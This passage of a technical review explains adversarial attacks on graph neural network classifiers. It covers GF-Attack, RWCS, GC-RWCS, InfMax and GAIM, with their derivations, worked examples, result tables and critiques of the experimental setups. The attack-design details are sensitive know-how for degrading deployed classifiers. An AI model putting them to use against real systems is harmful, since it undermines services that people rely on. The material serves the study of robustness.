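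On Cora, GF-Attack lowered a GCN's accuracy by 7.60 points in the conference version, by 5.56 in the journal version's poisoning test and by 4.76 in its evasion test. All three tests start from an accuracy of 80.20%, allow one edge flip and use a two-layer model. The conference version's method keeps the trained parameters fixed, so the evasion test is its closest match, yet the drop there is nearly three points smaller. Chang and colleagues do not explain the difference. RL-S2V's effect also shrank, from 5.20 points to 4.10 and 3.25, so the cause is probably a change in the experiment rather than in GF-Attack. GF-Attack's lead over RL-S2V is steadier, at 1.4 to 1.5 times the damage in all three tests.

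The DeepWalk results vary even more. Random flips on Citeseer lowered accuracy by 6.62 points in the conference version and by 1.44 in the journal version, which used different DeepWalk settings. Given this variation and the lack of error margins for GF-Attack, its 0.06-point gap behind $\mathcal A_{class}$ in the first table is not evidence that it is the weaker attack.

Even the highest figure for Cora is modest in absolute terms. If no node went from a wrong label to the right one, 7.60 points is 9.5% of the nodes that the GCN had classified correctly, and 4.76 points is 5.9%. In the one-edge tests by Ngo and colleagues, the best attack caused errors on 32.1% of Cora targets. Those targets were a different mix and the attackers knew more, but the gap suggests that attacks are considerably weaker without labels or predictions. Changing more edges strengthens the attack, and GF-Attack stayed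 ahead of the other attacks on Cora as the budget grew.

### Running time

On Citeseer, GF-Attack took an average of 12.78 seconds per target, compared with 146.58 for $\mathcal A_{class}$, 222.80 for RL-S2V and 0.19 for random flips. The conference version lists 42.21 seconds for the degree-based attack but describes it as faster than GF-Attack. The figure is probably the mistake, because looking up degrees should take almost no time.

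The slowest step for a large graph is the initial computation of eigenvalues and eigenvectors, because the time for a full decomposition grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes. An attacker has to do this only once per graph and can reuse the result for every target.

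## How random walks identify the nodes worth altering

GF-Attack can change edges at whichever node it targets, but an attacker on a real social network usually controls a few ordinary accounts and has little chance of altering a celebrity's. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Jiaqi Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) introduced an attack for this situation, and InfMax later built on it. (Jiaqi Ma is not the Ma who introduced ReWatt.) The attack is an untargeted evasion attack on node classification that changes features instead of edges. The attacker sees neither the victim model's parameters nor its predictions.

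### Choosing nodes, then altering features

The attacker first chooses a set $S$ of nodes under two limits:

$$|S|\le r,\qquad \tilde d_i\le m\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

Here $r$ is the maximum number of nodes the attacker may alter, and $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, including its self-loop. The limit $m$ prevents the attacker from altering the best-connected nodes.

The attacker then adds the same vector $\varepsilon$ to the features of every chosen node. This vector represents the attacker's knowledge of the subject. Someone attacking a spam detector, for example, might know that the number of links matters. Ma, Ding and Mei study only the choice of nodes, so they keep $\varepsilon$ fixed. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference where the paper was published, remarked that changes tailored to each node could do more damage.

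This setting is new in limiting which nodes the attacker can alter. The paper describes it as stricter than GF-Attack's on the grounds that GF-Attack needs the victim model's embeddings, but GF-Attack does not need them.

### How far a change travels

To choose well, the attacker needs to know how strongly a change at one node affects the output for another. In a GCN, a change spreads by one step per layer, much like a random walk. Imagine a walker who at each step either stays put or moves to one of the current node's neighbours, with the same probability for every option. These probabilities form the matrix

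$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1/\tilde d_i & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are neighbours or } i=j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the entry $[M^L]_{ji}$ of its $L$-th power is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$.

The derivation uses a variant of the GCN in which each layer takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, so $M$ replaces the filter $\hat A$. Without ReLUs, the features $X_i$ of node $i$ would affect the output $H_j$ for node $j$ through $[M^L]_{ji}$ times $W$, the product of the model's weight matrices. A change at $i$ can reach $j$ along many paths through the network, but with ReLUs a path is open only if no ReLU on it outputs zero.

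Xu and colleagues got round the problem by assuming that every path is open with the same probability $\rho$. The expected contributions of all the paths then add up to

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right]=\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W.$$

Since $\rho$ and $W$ are the same for every pair of nodes, only the graph determines which nodes have more influence. In the path 1–2–3, a two-step walk from account 1 ends at accounts 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Changing account 2's features should therefore have 2.5 times as much effect on account 1 as making the same change to account 3's features.

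Real ReLUs are not random switches, and a second NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the assumption would hold in practice. Its main support is a comparison on Cora. Xu and colleagues mapped the influence on selected nodes in trained GCNs with two, four and six layers, and the maps looked much like the corresponding random walks. This was a comparison by eye for a few nodes. The GCN of Kipf and Welling also departs from the walk in a predictable way, since

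$$[\hat A^L]_{ji}=\sqrt{\tilde d_j/\tilde d_i}\;[M^L]_{ji},$$

which gives well-connected nodes less influence than the walk suggests.

### The RWCS score

The next step is to turn influence into damage. Ma, Ding and Mei use the loss

$$\mathcal L=\sum_j\Big(\max_k H_{jk}-H_{jy_j}\Big),$$

where $H_{jk}$ is the model's score for class $k$ at node $j$ and $y_j$ is the correct class. A correctly labelled node contributes zero, and a mislabelled one contributes the lead of the wrong class over the right one.

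They also assume that every node has the same chance of belonging to each class and of suffering each kind of mistake. The average gradient of the loss with respect to $H_j$ is then the same vector $c$ for every node. To first order, adding $\varepsilon$ to node $i$ should raise the loss by

$$\mathbb E[\Delta_i]\approx C\sum_j[M^L]_{ji},\qquad C=\rho\,c^\top W\varepsilon.$$

This sum is over column $i$ of $M^L$, so the method is called RWCS, for random walk column sum. The attacker does not know $C$ but can rank the nodes without it, provided $C$ is positive. First-order changes add up, so the attack selects the $r$ permitted nodes with the highest scores.

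The RWCS score of node $i$ equals $\tilde d_i$ times the average of $1/\tilde d$ over the nodes where an $L$-step walk from $i$ ends. A node scores highly if it has many neighbours and the nodes around it have few. As walks get longer in a connected graph, the score becomes proportional to the node's degree. RWCS resembles PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a very long random walk with restarts visits them.

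The constant $C$ is a weak point in the derivation. The definition implies that the entry of $c$ for class $k$ is the share of nodes that the model assigns to $k$ minus the share that actually belongs to $k$. If a model predicts each class as often as it occurs, $c$ is zero and the formula gives zero damage for every node. For an accurate model, $c$ is close to zero. RWCS is therefore better understood as an estimate of how widely a change spreads than of how much harm it does.

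### Why the loss rises faster than the number of errors

Ma, Ding and Mei tested RWCS on a GCN trained on Citeseer, gradually strengthening the feature change. The loss rose almost linearly, as the first-order formula predicts, and much faster than when they chose nodes by degree, but accuracy soon stopped falling.

The loss partly explains this. A correctly classified node contributes zero, and a very small change leaves it at zero. To first order, the formula therefore counts only nodes the model already misclassifies, and raising their loss further adds no errors. The experiment measured cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which does respond at correctly classified nodes but also keeps growing at misclassified ones.

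The paper attributes this to diminishing returns as the attacker alters more nodes. Suppose accounts $a$ and $b$ have the same six friends, account $c$ has three other friends, and none of these friends has any other connections. With $L=1$, $a$ and $b$ each score 2.14 and $c$ scores 1.75, so an attacker who may alter two accounts picks $a$ and $b$. If one altered friend is enough to change an account's label, this changes the labels of six friends, the same six as altering $a$ alone. Altering $a$ and $c$ would change nine. RWCS still selects $a$ and $b$ because it counts the second account's effect on the shared friends as extra loss.

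The misclassification rate is then close to a submodular function, meaning that each added node contributes less the larger the set already is. Ma, Ding and Mei prove this under two strong conditions. First, altering more nodes must never correct a mistake. Second, more than $r/(r+1)$ of the nodes misled by any group of altered nodes must be ones that some single member of the group could mislead alone. For Cora, where the experiments set $r$ to 27, that is over 96%. This second condition is plausible only when the feature change is large. The experiments varied the strength of the change and the number of altered features, but not the number of altered nodes, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

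### The greedy correction

GC-RWCS, the greedily corrected version, spreads the chosen nodes out. It uses $L=4$ and two further parameters, $l=30$ and $k=1$.

1. In each row of $M^L$, it replaces the $l$ largest non-zero entries with 1 and all others with 0. Row $j$ now marks the 30 nodes with the most influence on node $j$.
2. It gives each node a score equal to its column sum, which counts the nodes it strongly influences.
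3. It selects the permitted node with the highest score.
4. It rules out all nodes within $k$ steps of the selected one.
5. It sets to zero every row in which the selected node has a 1, on the assumption that those nodes are now misled.
6. It recomputes the scores and returns to step 3 until it has $r$ nodes.

In the example, again with $L=1$, accounts $a$ and $b$ each start with a score of 7, and $c$ starts with 4. Once the attack selects $a$, the score of $b$ drops to 1, because only $b$ itself remains to be misled. The attack therefore selects $c$ next.

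Greedy selection has a guarantee when the function is close to submodular, but that guarantee would apply to an attacker who could measure the true misclassification rate. GC-RWCS instead maximises an estimated count of misclassified nodes, and the proof does not show how close this estimate is to the true count.

### Results on the citation networks

The experiments used Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, with 60% of the nodes for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, over 40 random splits. The attacker could alter 1% of the nodes (27 in Cora, 33 in Citeseer and 197 in Pubmed) and 2% of the features. The GCN had two layers. The JK-Net had seven and concatenated the outputs of all its layers. The table shows accuracy when the attacker could not alter the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. Betweenness ranks nodes by how many shortest paths between other nodes run through them.

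| Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JK-Net | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 72.9% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Random | 81.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 60.8% | 82.0% | 75.9% |
| Degree | 78.2% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 78.9% | 63.4% |
| Betweenness | 79.7% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 53.5% | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| PageRank | 79.4% | 71.6% | 70.1% | 61.5% | 80.3% | 71.3% |
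| RWCS | 79.5% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 60.8% | 79.8% | 70.7% |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5% | 52.7% | 65.1% | 46.6% | 77.3% | 62.1% |

GC-RWCS lowered accuracy the most in every case except Cora with a GCN, where choosing nodes by degree was slightly better. The correction matters, since RWCS without it never beat the degree rule and did worse than random choice against the JK-Net on Cora. GC-RWCS also did best against a GAT, lowering accuracy on Cora from 87.8% to 58.1%, while choosing by betweenness lowered it to 64.8%.

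Much of the damage comes from changing the features, regardless of which nodes are chosen. On Cora, the JK-Net lost 17.4 points of accuracy when the altered nodes were chosen at random and 33.5 when they were chosen with GC-RWCS. The GCN lost far less, probably because an altered node can affect only nodes within two steps of it, compared with seven in the JK-Net.

With the top 30% of nodes off limits, RWCS left the JK-Net's accuracy on Cora at 79.3%, while random choice lowered it to 70.7% and GC-RWCS lowered it to 59.1%. The formula for the RWCS score suggests that RWCS did worse than random choice because every permitted node has few neighbours, so the highest scores go to nodes in sparse parts of the graph. Cora contains small groups of documents with no link to the rest, and altering a node in one of these groups can affect predictions for only the few others in it.

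The attacker does not need to know the model's depth. Varying $L$ from 3 to 7 typically changed the accuracy after a GC-RWCS attack by less than two points.

The correction seems to matter less in graph classification, where each graph has only one label to change. Wang and colleagues used each method to pick 10% of the nodes in each graph, and GC-RWCS was never more than 0.6 points ahead of RWCS.

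### The source of the feature change

The features in these datasets have no stated meaning, so Ma, Ding and Mei had to simulate the attacker's domain knowledge. They computed the gradient of the victim model's loss with respect to each feature, averaged it over all nodes, and kept the 2% of features with the largest averages. The attack then changed each of these features by 1 in the direction that would raise the loss.

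This calculation needs the model's parameters and the correct labels, so the test was not fully black-box. The first NeurIPS reviewer also objected to this. The paper argues that the gradients supply only coarse information, which an expert would usually have anyway. The comparison between methods is still fair, because the choice of nodes does not use the gradients and all the methods in the table share the same feature change. The size of the accuracy losses is less informative, because a real attacker might choose less damaging features.

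In one experiment, the attacker did not use the victim model. Ma, Ding and Mei generated two artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes, with ten features per node, and told the attacker a couple of the features that mattered most for the labels. GC-RWCS was the best method in four of six tests, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points. In its most successful test, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0%, while choosing nodes at random lowered it to 79.3%.

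*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021), the follow-up that introduced InfMax, replaced the victim model's gradients with those of 20 separately trained GCNs. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. On Cora, GC-RWCS lowered a GCN's accuracy to 70.0%, compared with 77.6% for choosing nodes at random. The drop is larger than in 2020, but the new test added or subtracted 10 instead of 1. The 20 surrogate models needed labels for training, so this was still not restricted black-box access.

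GC-RWCS did less well in a later test by Yang, Li and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *GAIM*, also built the feature change from surrogate models but gave every victim model two layers. Against a GCN, GC-RWCS did no better than random choice on Cora (83.1% accuracy against 82.6%) or Pubmed (82.1% against 81.3%). On Citeseer it was clearly better than random (65.8% against 70.9%) but only tied with the degree rule, which beat it on the other two datasets. Against a GAT on Cora, however, it lowered accuracy to 54.4%, ten points lower than the degree rule did. The advantage of GC-RWCS therefore depends heavily on the victim model and the dataset. Yang and colleagues left it out of their tests on two larger graphs because it did not scale. For the larger of the two, with 232,965 nodes, $M^4$ has about 54 billion entries.

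## How InfMax turns the attack into influence maximisation

GC-RWCS uses hand-made rules to spread out the altered nodes, and no one has proved how close its choice comes to the best one. Ma, Deng and Mei replaced the rules with a single objective, the expected number of nodes that the victim model will misclassify. Their attack, InfMax, keeps the earlier setting. It is named after influence maximisation, a problem that computer scientists had already studied for marketing.

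### Influence maximisation and the linear threshold model

Suppose a company can give free samples of a new product to $k$ people, hoping that they will persuade their friends, who will persuade others in turn. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, asked which $k$ people the company should choose to win the most customers. One of the models they used is the linear threshold model. Each person $v$ gives every friend $w$ a weight $b_{vw}$, and the weights a person gives add up to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold $\theta_v$ between 0 and 1, and adopts the product once

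$$\sum_{w\ \text{has adopted}} b_{vw}\ \ge\ \theta_v.$$

Someone with four friends, each with weight 1/4, and a threshold of 0.6 therefore adopts the product once three of them have. This may push other people over their thresholds, and the process continues until nobody else adopts it.

People's real thresholds are unknown, so the model draws each one at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company then tries to maximise $\sigma(S)$, the expected number of adopters when it gives samples to the set $S$. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

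A simple greedy method still does well. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the person who raises $\sigma$ the most. Kempe and colleagues proved that $\sigma$ is submodular, and adding someone never lowers it. For functions with these two properties, an older theorem guarantees that

$$\sigma(S_{\text{greedy}})\ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac1e\right)\sigma(S^*)\ \approx\ 0.63\,\sigma(S^*),$$

where $S^*$ is the best set of the same size.

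They also tried the method on a network of 10,748 physicists, with edges between those who had written a paper together. Under the linear threshold model, greedy selection reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most connections. Many of the best-connected physicists were close together, so choosing all of them was wasteful. RWCS has the same weakness when it picks two accounts with the same friends.

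### From a margin to a threshold

In InfMax, a misclassified node takes the place of a customer. InfMax makes the same assumptions about the victim model as RWCS, so $\rho$ is again the probability that a path through the ReLUs is open. If the attacker adds the vector $\varepsilon$ to the features of every node in $S$, the class scores of node $j$ change on average by

$$\rho\,I_j(S)\,W\varepsilon,\qquad I_j(S)=\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji}.$$

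The influence of the altered nodes on $j$, written $I_j(S)$, is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at an altered node.

Suppose the model classifies $j$ correctly, so that the correct class $y_j$ leads each other class $k$ by a margin of $H_{jy_j}-H_{jk}$. The attack reduces this margin by $\rho\,I_j(S)\,[(W\varepsilon)_k-(W\varepsilon)_{y_j}]$, and class $k$ overtakes the correct class when the reduction exceeds the margin. Dividing one by the other gives the condition for an error:

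$$I_j(S)>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\min_{k}\ \frac{H_{jy_j}-H_{jk}}{\rho\,\big[(W\varepsilon)_k-(W\varepsilon)_{y_j}\big]}.$$

The minimum covers only the classes that the feature change favours over the correct one. The threshold is the node's margin divided by the effect that the feature change would have at full influence.

If the correct class leads by 0.6, for example, and the feature change would cut that lead by 3 at full influence, the threshold is 0.2. The model mislabels the node when more than a fifth of the random walks from it end at altered nodes. Making the feature change twice as strong halves the threshold to 0.1. A node with a threshold of 1 or more is safe, because the altered nodes' combined influence on it can never exceed 1.

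This is a variant of the linear threshold model with weights $[M^L]_{ji}$, which add up to 1 for each node $j$. The main difference is that errors do not spread from node to node. A wrong label does not change a node's features, so it does not affect the node's neighbours, and $M^L$ already covers all $L$ rounds of mixing. An altered node can also keep its correct label, whereas everyone who receives a free sample counts as a customer.

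RWCS adds up influence over all the nodes without accounting for their thresholds. This is a flaw because influence that stays below a node's threshold causes no error, and any influence beyond the threshold causes no further error.

### Why the thresholds are random

Ma, Deng and Mei show that choosing the best nodes is NP-hard. In one special case, $L=1$ and every threshold is so low that a node gets the wrong label if the attacker alters it or any one of its neighbours. To give every node the wrong label by altering $r$ nodes, the attacker must then find $r$ nodes such that every other node is next to at least one of them. This is the dominating set problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

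The attacker has a more basic difficulty, which is that the thresholds depend on the model's weights and scores. InfMax therefore treats them as random, as the linear threshold model does. If $F_j(x)$ is the probability that $\theta_j$ is below $x$, the expected number of errors is

$$h(S)=\sum_j F_j\big(I_j(S)\big).$$

This holds even if the thresholds of different nodes are related, because an expected count is the sum of the individual probabilities. The attacker can compute $h$ exactly from the graph once they assume a distribution. Kempe and colleagues had no such formula because adoptions in their model set off further adoptions, so they had to simulate the process 10,000 times for each set of people.

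Random thresholds also make greedy selection more reliable. With fixed thresholds, altering one node may achieve nothing until the attacker alters a second, and a greedy method will miss the combination because it considers one node at a time. Kempe and colleagues proved that, for fixed thresholds in general, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any useful factor of the best one, unless P = NP. Their proof uses a chain of adoptions, so it does not apply directly to InfMax, but fixed thresholds cause a milder form of the same problem there.

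The function $h$ is submodular if every $F_j$ is concave over the possible range of influence, meaning its curve never gets steeper as influence grows. Altering one more node then raises the chance of an error at $j$ by less if $j$ is already influenced more. When $h$ is submodular, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible $h$.

The guarantee applies to $h$, which depends on the distribution the attacker has assumed. It does not cover the number of errors a particular victim model makes, because that model's thresholds are fixed once training ends. The concavity assumption is also questionable. It requires thresholds near zero to be at least as common as larger ones, but a well-trained model may be confident about most nodes, leaving few with thresholds near zero.

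Still, InfMax has a clearer basis than GC-RWCS. The 2020 analysis assumed that altering more nodes never corrects a mistake and that nearly every error needs only one altered node. In InfMax, the first assumption follows from the model for any node that starts with the correct label, because more influence can only shrink that label's margin over the classes that the feature change favours. The second is unnecessary because $h$ counts the combined influence of several altered nodes.

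### InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm

Ma, Deng and Mei propose two strategies, which differ in the distribution they assume. InfMax-Unif assumes that every threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some number $a$. The objective is then

$$h(S)=\sum_j \min\left(\frac{I_j(S)}{a},\,1\right).$$

Influence on a node counts in proportion until it reaches $a$, and after that it adds nothing.

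The value of $a$ determines how far the attacker spreads the alterations. If $a=1$, as in the original linear threshold model, the cap never takes effect, because influence cannot exceed 1. The objective is then the sum of the chosen nodes' RWCS scores, so RWCS is a special case of InfMax-Unif. If $a$ is very small, even slight influence reaches the cap, and the objective is close to the number of nodes within $L$ steps of an altered node.

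InfMax-Norm assumes a normal distribution, whose cumulative curve levels off gradually instead of stopping at a cap, so extra influence on a node always adds a little. The curve is concave only above the mean, so the 63% guarantee holds only if the mean is zero or less.

### An example with nine nodes

Suppose two hubs, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are joined to the same four leaves and have no other edges. A separate path of three nodes has $b$ at its centre. The attacker may alter two nodes, with $L=1$ and $a=1/3$.

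With self-loops counted, each hub has degree 5, each leaf has degree 3, $b$ has degree 3 and each end of the path has degree 2. Altering $a_1$ therefore has an influence of 1/3 on each leaf and 1/5 on $a_1$, so $a_1$ has an RWCS score of $4/3+1/5\approx1.53$, as does $a_2$. The score of $b$ is $1/3+2\cdot 1/2\approx1.33$ and the other nodes score less, so RWCS picks the two hubs.

InfMax-Unif also starts with a hub. Altering $a_1$ brings all four leaves up to the cap and contributes 0.6 for $a_1$ itself, for a total of 4.6. Because the leaves are already at the cap, adding $a_2$ would raise the total by only 0.6. Adding $b$ raises it by 3, because $b$ and both ends of the path reach the cap. InfMax-Unif therefore picks $a_1$ and $b$.

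| | Altering $a_1$ and $a_2$ (RWCS) | Altering $a_1$ and $b$ (InfMax-Unif) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on each leaf | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Influence on $a_1$ | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Influence on $a_2$ | 1/5 | 0 |
| Influence on $b$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| Influence on each end of the path | 0 | 1/2 |
| InfMax-Unif objective | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Errors if every threshold is 0.3 | 4 | 7 |
| Errors if every threshold is 0.4 | 4 | 2 |

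If every true threshold is 0.3, InfMax-Unif misleads seven of the nine nodes and RWCS only four. But if every threshold is 0.4, one hub is no longer enough to mislead the leaves, and RWCS misleads more nodes. An attacker who assumes low thresholds spreads the alterations thinly, which misleads fewer nodes than concentrating them if the true thresholds are higher.

The last row also shows why fixed thresholds are difficult. With every threshold at 0.4, altering either hub alone causes no errors, but altering both causes four. An attacker who knew these thresholds and chose greedily would start with $b$, which causes two errors, and could then reach a total of at most three.

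### Results on the citation networks

Ma, Deng and Mei tested InfMax on the same three citation networks and three kinds of victim model used to test GC-RWCS, again with 40 trials and 1% of the nodes altered. With the best-connected 10% of nodes off limits, the accuracies for a GCN on Cora were as follows.

| Choice of nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% |
| Random | 77.6% |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0% |
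| InfMax-Unif | 68.8% |

InfMax-Unif reduced the model's accuracy by 16.7 points, about twice as much as random choice did. That is only 1.2 points more than GC-RWCS, so the older method already achieved most of the improvement over random choice.

In later tests by Yang and colleagues, across three models and three datasets, the accuracies after GC-RWCS, InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm attacks were never more than 1.7 points apart. This suggests that a method's exact objective makes little difference once it avoids wasting influence on nodes that are already misled. The main advance in InfMax is the theory, which explains why spreading out the selected nodes can work and when greedy selection is justified.

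### How strong the feature change is

In the threshold formula, $\varepsilon$ is given. In the experiments, Ma, Deng and Mei chose the features as in the 2020 study, but took the gradients from 20 surrogate GCNs instead of the victim model. They then changed each of the chosen 2% of features by 10, in whichever direction raised the surrogates' loss. Training the surrogates requires labels, but choosing the nodes requires only the graph and the assumed distribution of thresholds. An attacker without labels could therefore still run InfMax, but would have to guess from experience which features matter.

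A change of 10 is very large for these datasets. DGL, the software library used for the experiments, scales each document's feature values to add up to 1. Cora has 49,216 uses of words across its 2,708 documents, according to the dataset collection NetSet, or about 18 different words per document. Each word in a typical document therefore has a value of about 0.055, and absent words have a value of 0. The attack changes about 28 of Cora's 1,433 features, each by roughly 180 times the value of an ordinary word. Subtracting 10 makes a feature negative, which is impossible in a real document.

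Such a change is still large after the averaging in a GCN. If an altered document's influence on another document two steps away is 1/25, each altered feature still shifts the second document's average by 0.4, about seven times the value of an ordinary word. Many thresholds are therefore probably very low, which favours methods that reach as many nodes as possible. The main results are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work if the attacker had to write plausible documents.

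An appendix to the InfMax paper covers a more relevant range of strengths, between 0 and 1. Thresholds are inversely proportional to strength, so at a strength of 1 they are ten times as high as in the main experiments. Even then, the change to each feature is about 18 times the value of an ordinary word.

### How GAIM tailors the change to each node

InfMax assumes the same distribution of thresholds for every node and makes the same feature change to every node it alters. GAIM, the attack by Yang and colleagues, uses a surrogate model to estimate which nodes could be misclassified after each alteration, and computes a separate change for each altered node. It also keeps every feature within a permitted range.

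The surrogate is an SGC with class scores $\hat A^L X\Theta$, which the attacker trains on the target graph. Consider a node $i$ that the attacker may alter and a nearby node $j$ to which the surrogate gives the label $\hat c$. If the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to the features of $i$, the lead of another class $c$ over $\hat c$ at node $j$ becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}\sum_d \varepsilon_d\,(\Theta_{dc}-\Theta_{d\hat c})\;-\;m_{jc},$$

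where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the entry of $\hat A^L$ for the two nodes, the sum covers all features $d$, and $m_{jc}$ is the original lead of $\hat c$ over $c$. If some permitted change makes this expression positive, then altering $i$ alone is enough to give $j$ the label $c$ in the surrogate.

Yang and colleagues describe the search for the best change as a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum within fixed limits. It needs no special solver because each feature contributes separately. The attacker moves every feature to whichever end of its range helps more, then keeps only the most helpful changes that fit the budget.

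Suppose there are three words, each absent (0) or present (1), and the altered document contains only the second. The weights for class $c$ minus those for $\hat c$ are 2, −1 and 0.5, and $\alpha_{ij}=0.3$. Adding the first word contributes 0.6, removing the second contributes 0.3 and adding the third contributes 0.15. If the original lead is 0.5, adding the first word alone changes the label. A more distant document with $\alpha_{ij}=0.2$ and the same lead would need two changes, because adding the first word would contribute only 0.4.

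The score of node $i$ is the number of nearby nodes that it can push into the same wrong class:

$$S_i=\max_c\ \big|\{\,j:\ \text{altering } i \text{ can change the label of } j \text{ to } c\,\}\big|.$$

Requiring a single wrong class prevents the changes from working against each other. A word that makes one neighbour look like a paper on genetics might make another look less like a paper on neural networks.

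The best change can differ from one neighbour to another, so GAIM combines the most common ones into a final change for $i$. Yang and colleagues observed that the best changes for different neighbours tend to be very similar. This is because the neighbour $j$ affects the ranking of the features in the formula only through its current label $\hat c$. So for a given wrong class, all neighbours with the same current label have the same best change.

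GAIM then selects the permitted nodes with the highest scores. Each neighbour can count towards only one node's score, which prevents the overlap that weakens RWCS.

GAIM is cruder than InfMax in one respect. It counts an altered node's influence on a neighbour only if that node can change the neighbour's label by itself. If two altered nodes each supply 60% of the influence needed to change a neighbour's label, together they change it. GAIM counts neither contribution, whereas InfMax adds partial influences together.

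### GAIM's results

Yang and colleagues ran 20 trials with two-layer victim models. In the main tests on citation networks, the attacker could alter 1% of the nodes and 2% of the features, but could not alter the 10% of nodes with the most connections. The table gives the victim models' accuracy.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Random | Degree | InfMax-Unif | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, JK-Net | 88.0% | 79.5% | 72.3% | 79.9% | 64.6% |
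| Cora, GCN | 86.3% | 82.6% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 67.6% |
| Cora, GAT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 64.1% | 52.7% | 61.2% |
| Citeseer, JK-Net | 75.9% | 70.5% | 61.6% | 59.5% | 51.1% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 74.9% | 70.9% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 57.1% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 74.6% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| Pubmed, JK-Net | 86.1% | 79.1% | 66.1% | 83.9% | 52.4% |
| Pubmed, GCN | 85.0% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 81.8% | 61.1% |
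| Pubmed, GAT | 85.1% | 66.1% | 53.7% | 78.5% | 47.8% |

GAIM lowered accuracy the most in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the GAT on Cora, where InfMax-Unif lowered it by 8.5 points more than GAIM did. On Pubmed, GAIM lowered accuracy by an average of 31.6 points, going by the paper's table, but the paper's text gives 13.0.

InfMax-Unif did worse than random choice in five cases, including all three on Pubmed, whereas in the original study it did about twice as much damage as random choice to a GCN on Cora. One likely reason is a weaker feature change. Picking nodes at random is the same procedure in both studies, but it lowered that GCN's accuracy by 7.9 points in the original and only 3.7 here. Yang and colleagues built the change for the other attacks from 20 surrogate GCNs, as Ma, Deng and Mei had done, but do not state its strength. A weaker change raises the thresholds,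 so nodes under slight influence keep their correct labels. It is less clear why InfMax did worse than random choice, and differences between the two teams' implementations could also play a part.

The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of GAIM's lead comes from choosing better nodes, but a separate test by Yang and colleagues gives some indication. In that test, the full method lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 67.4%, while a version that used the same feature change for all its nodes lowered it only to 77.7%. More than half of the damage thus depended on tailoring the features. The shared-change version still did better than choosing nodes by degree did in the main test, which suggests that GAIM's choice of nodes helps too. Across the citation networks, using a shared change weakened the attack by an average of 7.4%, and dropping the single-class rule weakened it by 4.1%.

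GAIM also works on graphs too large for InfMax, because it examines only nearby pairs of nodes instead of computing all of $M^L$. Yang and colleagues tested it on Flickr, a network of 89,250 images, and on a larger Reddit network, altering 0.1% of the nodes and 5% of the features. On Flickr, GAIM reduced a GCN's accuracy from 51.9% to 44.5%, compared with 46.1% for the best simple rule. On Reddit, it reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%, while none of the simple rules brought it below 92.4%.

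Reddit's features are continuous numbers with no natural range, so Yang and colleagues let each one take any value between the lowest and highest in the whole dataset. They suggest that this wide range explains the large drop on Reddit. In the citation networks, each feature stays at 0 or 1, so the impossible values in the InfMax experiments cannot occur. But 2% of Cora's features is still about 28 words, more than the 18 in an average document.

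The number of altered nodes mattered more than the number of altered features. When the attacker could alter 5% of the nodes, the GCN's accuracy on the three citation networks fell to an average of 24.5%. Allowing more feature changes per node soon stopped helping the attacker, probably because a few words carry most of the information about a document's class.

GAIM can also target a particular class with small changes to the score. To lower accuracy on one class, it counts only neighbours that currently have that label. To make the model overuse a label, it counts only neighbours that it can push into that class. The first version reduced accuracy on the chosen class by an average of 69.4% on Cora and 35.9% on Citeseer, although Yang and colleagues chart only the three classes with the largest drops. The second version was somewhat less effective, since forcing one particular wrong label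 is harder than causing any error.

GAIM needs more information than InfMax to achieve these gains. Yang and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box because the attacker sees no parameters or predictions of the victim model. The attacker still needs the features of every node, the range that each feature may take, and labels to train the SGC. InfMax needs labels only for its feature change, and expert knowledge could replace them. GAIM uses the trained weights to choose both the nodes and the feature change, so an attacker without labels could not use it.

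## What each attacker must know

Researchers use "black-box" so loosely that the attacks are easier to compare by what each one requires. Yang and colleagues call GAIM strictly black-box although it trains on labels, and Ma and colleagues call ReWatt black-box although it may query the victim model thousands of times.

### What "black-box" means

Chang and colleagues sort attackers into three levels:

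- A white-box attacker has everything, including the parameters, labels, predictions, graph and features.
- A practical white-box attacker has everything except the parameters.
- A restricted black-box attacker has only the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix.

In the journal version, Chang and colleagues treat "practical white-box" as another name for gray-box. But the gray-box attacker in the survey by Jin and colleagues has labels and may see no predictions. The survey's black-box attacker, like ReWatt's, sees predictions but has no labels, which matches none of Chang's levels.

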